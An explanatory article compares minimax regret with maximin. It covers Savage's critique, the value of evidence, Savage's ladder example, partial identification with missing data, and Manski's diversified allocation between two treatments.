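# Minimax regret and the value of evidence under worst-case decision rules

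## What is minimax regret, and how does it differ from maximin?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between policies when nobody can put credible probabilities on the facts that decide which policy is best. The planner works out the most that each policy could fall short of the best achievable result, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The American statistician Leonard Savage defended the rule in 1951 against maximin, under which the planner picks the policy with the highest guaranteed result. Economists have since applied minimax regret to medical treatment, vaccination and climate policy. The two rules often lead to different policy choices. They can also lead to different decisions about whether to pay for research first, and Savage's complaint against maximin was in large part about this.

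### States, policies and welfare

The planner is whoever makes the decision, such as a health agency, a legislature or a single doctor, and has a set of policies to choose from. A *state of nature* is one complete way the unknown facts could be, and the *state space* is the set of all states the planner thinks possible. *Welfare*, written w(c, s), is a number measuring how good the result of policy c is in state s. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness. The two policies are to watch and wait or to treat aggressively at once. The states differ in how well the treatment prevents the illness and how bad its side effects are, and welfare accounts for both.

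A decision rule that uses no probabilities depends heavily on the list of states. It treats a far-fetched state on the list the same as a likely one, and it ignores any state missing from the list. Manski concedes that the list holds only "known unknowns" and that decision theory does not attempt to deal with possibilities nobody has conceived. He answers the concern about far-fetched states by saying that the list is subjective but not arbitrary, and that a planner should build it from plausible theory and the available data.

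Some choices need no rule. Policy d *weakly dominates* policy c if d yields at least as much welfare as c in every state and strictly more in at least one. Decision theorists agree that a planner should not choose c when d is available. The difficulty starts with what remains, where each policy does better than its rival in some state. A planner who does not know the true state cannot then simply maximise welfare, because the policy that achieves the maximum differs from state to state. The most anyone can offer is a reasonable way to choose, and there are three prominent candidates:

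- **Expected welfare.** Put a probability p(s) on each state and choose c to maximise the sum over all states of p(s) × w(c, s).
- **Maximin.** Choose c to maximise [the minimum over s of w(c, s)].
- **Minimax regret.** Choose c to minimise [the maximum over s of (best(s) − w(c, s))], where best(s) is the highest welfare that any available policy yields in state s.

The difference best(s) − w(c, s) is the *regret* of policy c in state s. It is zero when c is the best policy for that state and positive otherwise. Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, called this quantity "loss" because he found "regret" "charged with emotion" and liable to suggest that the planner eventually finds out how large the mistake was. Often the planner never finds out. For example, a doctor who chose to wait may never learn how the patient would have fared under treatment.

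### One choice, two answers

Suppose a planner must choose one of two policies for everyone. Policy A yields welfare of 0.5 in every state, and policy B yields between 0.2 and 0.9 depending on the state. For example, A could be an old treatment and B a new one, with welfare measured as the share of patients who recover.

| | Welfare if B is at its worst | Welfare if B is at its best | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
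|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 (regret 0) | 0.5 (regret 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Policy B | 0.2 (regret 0.3) | 0.9 (regret 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The states in between don't affect either policy's maximum regret, which occurs at one end of B's range. Maximin picks A because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for B. Minimax regret picks B because the planner forgoes at most 0.3 by adopting B, compared with 0.4 by staying with A.

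A planner who maximises expected welfare also needs probabilities for B's possible outcomes. If only the two ends of B's range were possible, B would have the higher expected welfare whenever the probability of the good end exceeded three sevenths, or about 43 percent. Maximin and minimax regret are for planners who have no credible estimate of that probability.

Manski gives the general version for two policies. Let A's welfare lie between L_A and U_A, and B's between L_B and U_B, with every combination possible and neither policy dominant. Maximin compares only L_A and L_B. The largest regret of A is U_B − L_A, which arises when A is at its worst and B at its best, and the largest regret of B is U_A − L_B. Minimax regret therefore picks B when U_B − L_A > U_A − L_B, or equivalently when L_B + U_B > L_A + U_A. This means it picks the policy with the higher midpoint (0.55 for B, 0.5 for A).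 The midpoint shortcut fails with more than two policies, and it also assumes that everyone gets the same policy. Under minimax regret, a planner who could give A to some people and B to the rest would do so.

### Why the rules differ

Maximin does not use the 0.9 at the top of B's range, and would pick A even if that figure were 0.51 or 1. Under minimax regret, the top of B's range determines A's regret, so the choice depends on it. B wins if the top is above 0.8, A wins if it is below, and the two policies tie at 0.8. Maximin ranks policies by their worst outcome in absolute terms, while minimax regret ranks them by their worst outcome relative to what the planner could have achieved in the same state.

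The two rules also differ when something beyond the planner's control changes welfare. Consider only the two end states, and suppose that in the state where B does badly, a windfall adds 0.4 to welfare under either policy. A now yields 0.9 in that state and 0.5 in the other, while B yields 0.6 and 0.9. The gap between the policies in each state is the same as before, so the regrets are unchanged and minimax regret still picks B. Maximin switches from A to B, since B's worst case is now 0.6 and A's is 0.5, even though the planner's choice has no effect on the windfall. Savage makes the same point with a guessing game in which the player pays a tax of 10 or collects a bonus of 20 depending on which coins are on the table. Neither amount counts toward the player's loss, because no guess can affect it.

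Whether that counts in favour of minimax regret depends on the planner's purpose. An agency whose first duty is to keep people above some minimum level of welfare has a reason to look at absolute welfare, including windfalls, which makes A a sensible choice in the original example. If an agency is instead trying to choose well among its available options, it has more reason to compare each result with the best achievable one. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, takes the second view because a policy with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every state.

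Maximin and minimax regret agree when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. If that constant is W, a policy's regret in any state is W minus its welfare there. Its largest regret is therefore W minus its lowest welfare, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the lowest welfare. For example, if A yielded 0.9 and B yielded 0.2 in one state, while A yielded 0.5 and B yielded 0.9 in the other, the best achievable welfare would be 0.9 in both. Both rules would pick A, with a lowest welfare of 0.5 and a largest regret of 0.4. Many textbook problems in statistics have this form. In estimating an unknown quantity, for instance, a correct estimate has zero loss whatever the quantity is.

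### From Wald to Savage

Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) supplied the framework. Wald treated a statistical problem as a choice of action, in which the experimenter chooses in advance which observations to make and what to do after each possible result. He scored each such plan by its average loss in each possible state and studied the plan whose highest average loss is lowest. He defended this minimax rule only briefly, saying that it seemed reasonable when prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. If loss is defined as negative welfare, Wald's rule is maximin.

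Savage replied in 1951 that the rule was "ultra-pessimistic" and proposed measuring loss relative to the best achievable result instead. Manski quotes this criticism in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Savage may not deserve sole credit for the new version. He recalled that Wald, in conversation, treated it as Savage's invention, but Savage thought Wald had more than foreshadowed it, since the two versions agree on the problems Wald regarded as typical. Sinn (1980) credits minimax regret to Jürg Niehans as well as to Savage. Niehans's *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948), about how prices form under uncertain expectations, appeared three years before Savage's article.

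Savage did not find the rule compelling in every case. His counterexample, from a book first published in 1954, is an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. His version of the rule lets the planner choose at random, and here it prescribes tossing a fair coin because it gives the far-fetched state as much weight as the likely one, although betting against obsolescence was plainly the sounder choice. He found the rule persuasive when the largest regret is small compared with what the rival policies put at risk. If someone with a tip then urges another course, the planner can answer that the rule's choice can lose only a little, whereas the alternative could lose much more. He thought such problems arise because the loss from making an observation is often small compared with the stakes, so a plan that includes one can have a small maximum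 loss.

### Ambiguity and missing data

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which policy is best when the planner cannot put credible probabilities on the states. The term comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who used it in this sense in 1961. A planner choosing between policies A and B faces ambiguity if A is better in some possible states and B is better in others.

Econometricians separate two obstacles to learning from data. Statistical imprecision comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains however large the sample becomes. A quantity is *partially identified* when even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range. The *identified set* is the range that the data and credible assumptions leave open, and Manski uses it as the planner's state space.

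The plainest case is missing outcomes. Suppose an agency wants the recovery rate under some treatment but loses track of part of the group it treated. The true rate is a weighted average:

recovery rate = (rate among those observed × share observed) + (rate among those missing × share missing)

The data reveal every term except the rate among the missing, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bound:

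(rate among observed × share observed) ≤ recovery rate ≤ (rate among observed × share observed) + share missing

Manski derives this bound for the probability that an outcome falls at or below any given level, and the same arithmetic applies to a recovery rate. The width of the bound equals the share of outcomes that are missing.

Policy B's range could have arisen in this way. Suppose an agency gave B to a very large random sample of patients, lost track of 70 percent of them, and found that two thirds of the remaining 30 percent had recovered. The overall recovery rate is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if none of the missing patients recovered, and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if all of them did. Treating ten times as many patients would make the two-thirds estimate more precise, but the range would stay 0.7 wide as long as the agency still lost track of 70 percent of them.

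Researchers commonly resolve this ambiguity by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others. B's recovery rate is then 0.67, which is higher than A's. But patients may have stopped turning up because they felt well or because they died, and the data don't show which. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

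Weaker assumptions can still be informative. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians bound a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume that the three groups of patients have the same true probability, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out would not change this result.

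Even perfect records leave the problem in place, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done under a treatment they didn't get. If doctors chose who got B, and we know nothing about how they chose, the range of possible recovery rates for B across the whole population is as wide as the share of people who got something else.

### What "value of evidence" means

A planner who can commission a study chooses among *decision rules*, which are plans fixed in advance that specify an action for each possible result. For example, a rule might be to adopt B if more than half of the traced patients recovered and otherwise keep A. A *no-data rule* prescribes the same action whatever the result. Following Wald, the planner scores a decision rule in each state by its average welfare over all possible samples. For a choice between two policies, regret in a given state is then the probability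 of choosing the worse policy times the welfare lost by doing so. A rule that wrongly keeps A in one sample out of ten, in the state where B yields 0.9, has a regret there of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

The *value of evidence* is how much access to the evidence improves a rule's own worst-case score, judged before the result is known. Under maximin, it is the increase in the highest worst-case welfare the planner can secure. Under minimax regret, it is the decrease in the smallest maximum regret. Both are in units of welfare, but they measure different things, so a gain of 0.1 in one is not interchangeable with a gain of 0.1 in the other. Regret is measured against the best achievable welfare in each state. Access to a study doesn't change this benchmark because, as Savage points out, someone who already knew the state would have no use for an observation.

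Free evidence can have zero value on this definition, but never negative value. The planner can always use a no-data rule, so the best score with the evidence is at least as good as the best score without it.

One can also judge evidence after the result is in, by comparing the planner's scores on the shortened and original lists of states. Suppose the agency traces half of the missing patients, which halves the width of B's range. If all the traced patients recovered, the range becomes 0.55 to 0.9 and B dominates A. The maximin score rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and maximum regret falls from 0.3 to zero. If none of them recovered, the range becomes 0.2 to 0.55 and both rules pick A. The maximin score stays at 0.5, but maximum regret falls from 0.3 to 0.05 because a planner who would have adopted B now avoids it.

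Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that scores of this kind cannot get worse after the evidence is seen either, because ruling out states cannot make the worst remaining state worse. An average can fall when evidence rules out states. For example, a planner who gave even odds to 0.2 and 0.9 would expect 0.55 from B, but on learning that the truth is 0.2 would switch to A and expect 0.5.

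The after-the-fact figures depend on the result, but the agency has to decide whether to pay for the tracing before it knows the result. Manski shows that the value judged in advance is at least the smallest of these figures and at most the largest.

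## Why can a maximin planner place no value on evidence?

A maximin planner values a study only if it raises the lowest welfare the planner can guarantee. Often no study can do this, because the planner already has a policy that does as well as possible in the worst state. This was the second half of Savage's complaint in 1951. In a passage that Manski quotes, he called it absurd that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" should stop a person from acting as if completely ignorant. This fault is called *ultrapessimism*.

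### Savage's ladder

Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives an example with two policies and two states. A person about to use a ladder realises that it may be dangerously defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one lowers welfare by one unit in either state. Using it leads to an injury that lowers welfare by ten units if the ladder is defective, and raises welfare by one unit if it is sound.

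| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the ladder | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Use the ladder | −10 | 1 | −10 |

Maximin says to replace the ladder, and Savage allows that this may not seem objectionable in itself. The trouble starts when the person can test the ladder first, free of charge. Suppose the test wrongly passes a defective ladder one time in 1,000 and correctly passes a sound one 99 times in 100. Someone who follows the test can then expect:

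- 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × (−10) = −1.009 if the ladder is defective
- 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 if the ladder is sound

Compared with always replacing the ladder, following the test loses 0.009 if the ladder is defective and gains 1.98 if it is sound. Under maximin, the person still replaces the ladder whatever the test shows, because the worst-case payoff is −1.009 from following the test and −1 from always replacing. A more accurate test would not change this as long as it sometimes passed a defective ladder. Under minimax regret, the person would follow the test, since doing so cuts the largest regret from 2 to 0.02.

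If a test never makes mistakes, maximin ranks using the ladder only when it passes equally with always replacing it. Using the ladder only when it passes yields −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound, so the lowest welfare is −1, the same as for always replacing it. Savage's claim that the person has no choice but to discard the ladder, however relevant the observation, is therefore slightly too strong in this case. Savage pairs his minimax rule with a principle against choosing weakly dominated plans, and adding that principle to maximin would break the tie in favour of using the test. But a maximin planner would still pay nothing for a perfect test, because the highest welfare the planner can guarantee is −1 with or without it.

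### Testing policy B

The same thing happens in the choice between policy A, which yields 0.5 in every state, and policy B, which yields between 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose an experiment would reveal B's exact value. The best plan is to adopt B if its value is above 0.5 and keep A otherwise. This plan yields 0.9 if B is at its best, but only 0.5 in every state where B is worth 0.5 or less. A maximin planner can therefore guarantee 0.5 with or without the experiment, and so places no value on it in advance. If running the experiment lowered welfare by 0.001, the guarantee would fall to 0.499 and the planner would turn it down, even though the result could raise welfare by as much as 0.4.

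Real trials are less informative than this, and maximin treats them more harshly. Manski works through the case of a planner who knows the recovery rate under the old treatment and can try the new one on N patients. The plan specifies how many of them must recover before everyone gets the new treatment. If the old treatment's rate is 0.5 and the new one's true rate is b, then

expected welfare = 0.5 + (b − 0.5) × (probability that the trial leads to adoption)

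When b is below 0.5, the second term is negative unless the probability of adoption is zero. If b is also above zero, any plan that adopts the new treatment after some result has a chance of adopting it by luck. Every such plan therefore does worse than 0.5 in some state, so the maximin plan is to keep the old treatment whatever the trial shows.

Even an extremely cautious plan fails this test. Suppose the agency gives B to ten patients and adopts it only if all ten recover. If B's true rate is 0.9, the agency adopts it about 35 percent of the time, and expected welfare rises from 0.5 to 0.64. The plan does worst when B's true rate is about 0.45. The chance that all ten patients recover is then about 0.04 percent, and adopting B lowers welfare by about 0.05. Expected welfare is therefore 0.49998, and maximin rejects the plan because this is 0.00002 lower than it would be without the trial.

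This no-data result for a known status quo and an uncertain innovation goes back to *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004), which studies how a planner should use the results of a randomised experiment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) compares the two rules in common trial designs with balanced treatment groups. In these trials, a planner using minimax regret comes close to picking whichever treatment had the better average outcome, while a planner using maximin ignores the data.

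### The general result

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a more general version. Their planner can give a new policy B to any share of the population, from none to all, and leave the rest with the status quo A. The theorem's one condition is that A's lowest welfare across all states equals its lowest welfare across the states where A is at least as good as B. In other words, the status quo must reach its worst level, or come arbitrarily close to it, in states where switching to B would not help.

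If the condition holds, keeping A regardless of the data is a maximin decision rule, and the welfare level it guarantees is A's lowest. To prove this, let gap(s) be B's welfare minus A's welfare in state s. For any decision rule, let q(s) be the share of people who would get B, averaged across all the samples that could arise in state s.

1. The rule's expected welfare in state s is w(A, s) + q(s) × gap(s).
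2. Where A is at least as good as B, the gap is zero or negative. Since q(s) cannot be negative, the rule yields at most w(A, s) in those states. Its lowest welfare overall is therefore no higher than A's lowest welfare across those states.
3. Always keeping A means that q(s) is zero everywhere, so this plan guarantees A's lowest welfare across all states.
4. The condition says that the ceiling in step 2 equals the guarantee in step 3. No decision rule can guarantee more than always keeping A.

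The argument assumes only one thing about the data, that q(s) is zero or more, so it holds regardless of how large the sample is, how precise the measurements are or how relevant they are to the decision. The paper assumes normally distributed data, but this proof doesn't need that assumption and would hold even if the experiment revealed the true state.

In one of the paper's examples, a planner must decide whether to adopt a policy that other countries have already tried. The planner has estimates of the policy's effect in each of those countries and assumes that the effect can differ only so much between two countries, with a limit that depends on how different they are. Welfare under the status quo is set at zero. The maximin planner never adopts the policy, however many of the estimates show large benefits, because the planner could not rule out a harmful effect at home before seeing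 them.

In Manski's 2004 setting, welfare under the status quo is the same in every state, so the condition holds as long as the innovation is no better in at least one state. A large enough sample in his experiment would also reveal the better treatment. Montiel Olea and colleagues drop both restrictions, so their theorem applies even when the results of the status quo are uncertain and no amount of data can show which policy is better. For example, suppose A yields 0.4 and B yields 0.2 in one state, while A yields 0.6 and B yields 0.9 in the other. A does worst in the first state, where it still beats B, so the condition holds. The planner can guarantee 0.4 by keeping A, and a perfect experiment would not raise that figure.

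By the theorem, ignoring the data is a maximin rule, but there may be others. Montiel Olea and colleagues remark that when both policies have unknown results and either could be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically maximin. No rule can then guarantee any level of welfare, so they all tie. A tie can also arise when welfare has a lower limit. Consider two new treatments that might each cure anywhere from none to all of the patients. Every decision rule scores zero in the state where both cure nobody, so maximin ranks adopting the treatment that did better in a large trial no higher than adopting the one that did worse.

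Parmigiani argued in 1992 that a planner who uses minimax regret can also ignore relevant evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues think this problem is more serious for maximin when the state space describes a realistic decision.

### When maximin does value evidence

A planner with perfect evidence could pick the best policy in every state. The guaranteed level would then be the lowest value that best(s) takes in any state, which gives a formula for what perfect evidence is worth under maximin:

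[the minimum over s of best(s)] − [the maximum over c of the minimum over s of w(c, s)]

Imperfect evidence cannot be worth more than this. In the original A/B example both terms equal 0.5, because A already delivers the best achievable result in the states where that result is lowest. With two policies, evidence can have positive value only if each policy does better than the other wherever the other does its worst. Otherwise the theorem's condition holds for one of them, and the planner loses nothing by sticking to that policy.

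Manski gives an example in which policy A yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and policy B does the reverse. Either policy alone guarantees only 0, but a planner who ran an experiment that revealed the state could guarantee 1. A planner who can give each policy to half the population, or choose by tossing a coin, can secure 0.5 without evidence. The experiment is worth 0.5 to that planner, and 1 to a planner who must pick one policy without randomizing.

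Many ordinary statistical problems resemble this example, which may be why the fault is easy to miss. When a planner estimates an unknown quantity, any fixed guess is badly wrong in some state where a different guess would have been right, so maximin uses data.

The value of evidence under maximin can also change for reasons unrelated to the choice between the policies. In the earlier example, a windfall adds 0.4 to welfare in the state where B does badly. A planner who must choose one policy for everyone can then guarantee 0.6 by adopting B, or 0.9 with a perfect experiment. The experiment is therefore worth 0.3 with the windfall and nothing without it, even though it reveals the same fact and the policies differ by the same amounts in both cases. Research into AI timelines can likewise gain value for a maximin planner when preparing has its worst result in one state and not preparing has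 its worst result in another.

This makes more sense as a measure of how far the experiment can raise the planner's minimum, since the windfall has removed the worst case that used to set that minimum. It is hard to defend as a measure of how useful the experiment is for choosing between A and B.

### Before and after the result

A planner who would pay nothing for an experiment may still act on its result. If someone else pays for the perfect experiment and it shows that B is worth 0.9, the planner can rule out the states in which B is worth less. The planner then adopts B, and the guaranteed level rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In hindsight, the experiment's value ranges from zero, if B is worth 0.5 or less, to 0.4, if B is worth 0.9.

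When the evidence rules out states with certainty, as this experiment does, its value in advance equals the smallest of these after-the-fact figures. The planner scores a plan by its worst outcome, and so in effect assumes that the study will give the least helpful answer possible. In the A/B example, the least helpful answer is that B is no better than A, which would leave the guarantee unchanged.

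Sample data rarely rule out states for certain. If 100 out of 100 trial patients recover on B, a true recovery rate of 0.2 is extremely improbable but still possible. Maximin ignores how improbable it is, so a planner who reapplies the rule after such a trial still keeps A. The planner could avoid this by dropping every state outside a confidence interval, the range of values that a standard statistical procedure treats as compatible with the data. But Manski points out that Wald's theory does not justify dropping those states, and that plans of this kind should be judged by their performance across the full state space. Like the plan that required ten recoveries out of ten, this one sometimes adopts B by mistake, so its guarantee across that space is slightly below 0.5.

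A planner who reapplies a worst-case rule after each observation can also end up worse off than one who doesn't look. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) compares a person who chooses a complete plan in advance with one who waits for the observation and then minimises the worst expected loss given the result. The person who waits may be willing to pay not to receive information.

Suppose, for example, that an outcome is 1 with a known probability of two thirds and 0 otherwise, and that nobody knows how it relates to some signal. Without the signal, the best prediction is 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Once the signal arrives, the chance of a 1 given that signal could be anything from zero to one. The only way to limit the worst case is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. Someone who fixed a plan before seeing the signal would predict 1 whatever it was and keep the error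 rate at one third.

Here the signal makes an unknown relationship between signal and outcome matter when it previously did not. It does not rule out any of the possible relationships, unlike the perfect experiment on B, which rules out states. *When Ignorance is Bliss* treats ignoring the signal as reasonable in such cases, so a no-data rule does not always indicate a mistake.

### The case for a guarantee

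The best defence of maximin is that it delivers the highest guarantee available. Keeping A yields 0.5 whatever the facts are, while neither choosing B nor waiting for a trial of B guarantees as much. If money for research comes out of the planner's welfare, it lowers the guarantee. Suppose that a welfare of 0.5 is just enough to keep a community alive. A planner responsible for that community would be right to refuse an experiment that might improve life but could not raise the minimum.

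Savage once defended minimax regret in similar terms, arguing that its user can say exactly how much there is to lose. He had lost confidence in that defence by the second edition of his book, and in its preface he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

The defence works only if the minimum the planner must protect is the highest one available. An agency required to keep expected welfare above 0.49 could run the ten-patient trial of B, because expected welfare under that plan never falls below 0.49998 and B might turn out to be much better than A. Such an agency has a reason to respect a minimum, but no obvious reason to make that minimum as high as possible regardless of the benefits it gives up.

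A planner can also be cautious about disasters without using maximin. Suppose the injury from a defective ladder were worth −10,000 instead of −10. Following the imperfect test would then yield about −11 if the ladder were defective, which is a regret of about 10. Always replacing the ladder has a largest regret of 2, so minimax regret, like maximin, would favour that over following the test. The two rules disagree about the original ladder, where following the test risks an expected loss of 0.009 for a possible gain of 1.98.

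## Why does minimax regret divide its choice between policies?

In most of the examples so far, the planner has had to give everyone the same policy, but many real planners can divide a population between policies. A health agency, for example, can give a new treatment to randomly chosen patients and the old one to the rest. This is called *fractional allocation* or *diversification*. A planner who can diversify and follows minimax regret will do so when it is unclear which of two policies is better.

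*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) introduces the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that exactly one of two treatments works, but they don't know which, and taking both is fatal. There is no time for a trial. If an agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole community lives or the whole community dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, half will certainly survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either. Minimax regret favours the even split because it cuts the most the agency could lose through a wrong choice from the whole community to half of it.

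### Deriving the allocation

Let δ be the share of people who get policy B, while the rest get A. Average welfare in state s is then

w(A, s) + δ × [w(B, s) − w(A, s)]

Let M(A) be the largest amount by which A beats B in any state, and M(B) the largest amount by which B beats A. Both are positive whenever it is uncertain which policy is better. Manski's formula follows in four steps.

1. In a state where A is better, the ideal is to give everyone A. Each person who gets B instead loses the gap between the two policies, so regret is δ times that gap. Its largest value is δ × M(A).
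2. In a state where B is better, the loss falls on the people who get A. The largest regret in these states is (1 − δ) × M(B).
3. The largest regret overall is the larger of these two amounts. Raising δ increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of them is as small as possible when they are equal.
4. Setting δ × M(A) equal to (1 − δ) × M(B) and solving for δ gives the share for B:

δ = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

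At this share, the largest regret is M(A) × M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)].

In the running example, A yields 0.5 in every state and B yields between 0.2 and 0.9. M(A) is therefore 0.3 and M(B) is 0.4, so B's share is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent.

| Share given B | Regret if B is at its worst | Regret if B is at its best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
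| 57% | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Dividing people between the policies cuts the largest regret to about 0.171, from 0.3 for the best undivided choice. But it also guarantees some regret, because some people always get the worse policy. Giving everyone B, by contrast, has no regret if B turns out well.

The largest regret under the formula is always below the smaller of M(A) and M(B), but never below half of it. It equals half only when M(A) and M(B) are equal, as in x-pox. The same equality explains the coin toss in Savage's bet on the combustion engine, where each side could win or lose the same amount.

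When A's welfare is known, B's share is simply the fraction of B's range that lies above A. Here B's range is 0.7 wide and 0.4 of it lies above 0.5. When both policies are uncertain and every combination of their values is possible, the share is

δ = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_A − L_B) + (U_B − L_A)]

where L and U again stand for the lowest and highest welfare of each policy.

A divided choice is also less sensitive to small changes in the planner's estimates. If the top of B's range fell from 0.81 to 0.79, a planner who had to choose one policy for everyone would switch the whole population from B to A, whereas one who could divide the population would lower B's share from about 51 to 49 percent.

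### The same choice under maximin and expected welfare

Maximin gives everyone A. Any allocation that includes B does worst when B yields 0.2. Average welfare is then 0.5 − 0.3δ, which is highest when nobody gets B. Whenever both policies can be at their worst in the same state, maximin gives everyone the policy with the higher minimum. It can favour dividing only when the two policies do badly in different states, as in X-pox, where maximin also recommends the even split.

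If welfare is the average across people, a planner who maximises expected welfare has no reason to divide them between A and B, because each additional person who gets B changes expected welfare by the same amount. If only the two ends of B's range are possible, the planner should give everyone B when the probability of the good end is above three sevenths and everyone A when it is below. At exactly three sevenths, every division is equally good.

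For this planner, dividing wastes welfare. At even odds, giving B to 57 percent of people yields expected welfare of about 0.529, compared with 0.55 from giving it to everyone. But the minimax-regret planner has no credible probability to work with. Whatever probability someone later proposes, the divided allocation will fall short of the best choice for that probability by at most 0.171.

Investors who maximise expected utility often spread their money too, but they do so because they are averse to risk. They value an extra dollar less when they are already rich, so a gain doesn't make up for an equally likely loss of the same size. Minimax regret divides its choice even when each additional unit of welfare counts the same as the last.

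### When welfare is a curved function of the average

A planner might also value gains differently at different levels. Raising the recovery rate from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, could matter more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Manski allows for this by letting welfare be f(average) for any increasing function f. He shows that if f is continuous and the better policy is in doubt, minimax regret still divides people between the two policies. Giving everyone A has zero regret in the states where A is better. Moving a few people to B therefore adds little regret in those states, and it reduces the large regret in the states where B is much better. The same argument applies in reverse to giving everyone B.

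The share does change, and Manski works it out for the logarithm. A given percentage change in the average then counts the same at any level. If the extreme combinations of A's and B's values are possible, the share for B is

δ = U_A(U_B − L_A) / [U_A(U_B − L_A) + U_B(U_A − L_B)]

In the running example this is 0.2/0.47, or about 43 percent, compared with 57 percent before. Subtracting logarithms amounts to taking ratios, so the planner now balances proportional shortfalls. At 43 percent, average recovery is about 74 percent of the best achievable rate whether B is at its worst or its best. At 57 percent, it would be 66 percent of the best achievable rate with B at its worst and 81 percent with B at its best.

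A curved welfare function also gives a planner who maximizes expected welfare a reason to divide people between A and B. If welfare is logarithmic and B's outcome can only be at the top or bottom of its range, that planner would divide whenever the probability of the top was between about 43 and 77 percent. At even odds, about 21 percent of people would get B. A maximin planner would still give everyone A, because the curvature does not change which outcome is worst.

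This is a practical advantage of maximin, which requires the planner only to rank outcomes. A planner who uses minimax regret must also say how much better one outcome is than another, and that judgment can change the result. In the example, replacing the plain average with its logarithm turns a majority for B into a majority for A.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that a person's result depends only on that person's own treatment. Economists call this individualistic response, and it fails when one person's treatment affects others. Vaccinating half a population, for instance, also protects some of the other half. *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski 2023) describes an application to tuberculosis clinics that Manski and Rachel Cassidy published in 2019. The application assumes that treatment does not affect transmission, which is a strong assumption for an infectious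 disease. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski shows that minimax regret also divides its choice in a large class of problems where treatments interact. The simple formula does not give the share in those problems, because average welfare is not a linear function of δ.

The planner must also be able to treat people differently. A doctor with one patient has to choose either A or B, and so does someone who has caught x-pox and is choosing their own treatment. Tossing a coin weighted 57 to 43 in favour of B would give the same regret on average, but the result would still be all A or all B. With a large population, random assignment makes the intermediate result practically certain, because the two groups would respond to the same treatment in nearly the same way.

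Running two policies side by side can cost more than running one. Manski considers a fixed cost that the planner pays only when the allocation is divided, and finds that the minimax-regret choice may then be a single policy. In the running example, dividing lowers the largest regret by about 0.129, so it is worthwhile only if the fixed cost is less than that. If welfare is the share of patients who recover, 0.129 is about 13 recoveries per 100 patients, which would be a very large administrative cost.

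The guarantee of a divided choice holds only when there are two policies. Stoye showed in 2007 that with three or more, minimax regret does not always divide its choice.

### Equal treatment of equals

Dividing money between stocks and bonds is uncontroversial, but Manski reports that proposals to divide people between treatments have proved controversial because this seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. Two patients whom the agency cannot tell apart would receive different treatments, and one of them might die as a result. The principle concerns how a government should treat people, so showing that division improves average welfare in the worst case does not answer the objection.

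Manski replies by distinguishing equal treatment before a random draw from equal treatment after it. Random allocation gives everyone the same chance of getting each treatment, but people end up with different treatments and different results. In x-pox, giving everyone the same treatment is equal in both senses, and the outcome is also equal because everyone lives or everyone dies. Randomly splitting the community in half is equal only before the draw, since half the people then die.

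Democracies usually insist on equality after the draw. Manski notes that Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax, and that the Constitution's Equal Protection clause subjects everyone in a jurisdiction to the same laws. But he also lists policies that offer only equal chances:

- random tax audits, drug tests and airport screening
- random calls for jury service
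- the lotteries for Green Cards and for the Vietnam draft

These precedents support him only in part. Lotteries of this kind share out a burden or benefit that cannot or need not go to everyone. A jury needs only twelve people, for example, and the Vietnam draft did not need every eligible man. But an agency that divides people between A and B could instead give everyone the same treatment.

Manski argues that randomised clinical trials are a closer match. Modern medical ethics permits them only under *clinical equipoise*, when nobody can yet say which treatment is better, and he considers this essentially a synonym for ambiguity. Trials produce evidence by deliberately giving people equal chances but unequal treatment. A divided policy does the same, so it can also inform later choices. However, participants in medical trials are volunteers, whereas a divided policy draws people from the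 whole population. The precedent for that is weaker, although American federalism is a partial one because it lets states try different laws on their own residents.

A planner who accepts the objection can still use minimax regret by counting unequal treatment as a loss, which Manski models as the same kind of fixed cost as before. In the running example, the planner would stop dividing only if uniform treatment were worth more than about 13 recoveries per 100 patients. A society that regards equality after the draw as a strict duty would not trade it for any number of recoveries, and would have to choose a single policy.

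### Policies that cannot be split among people

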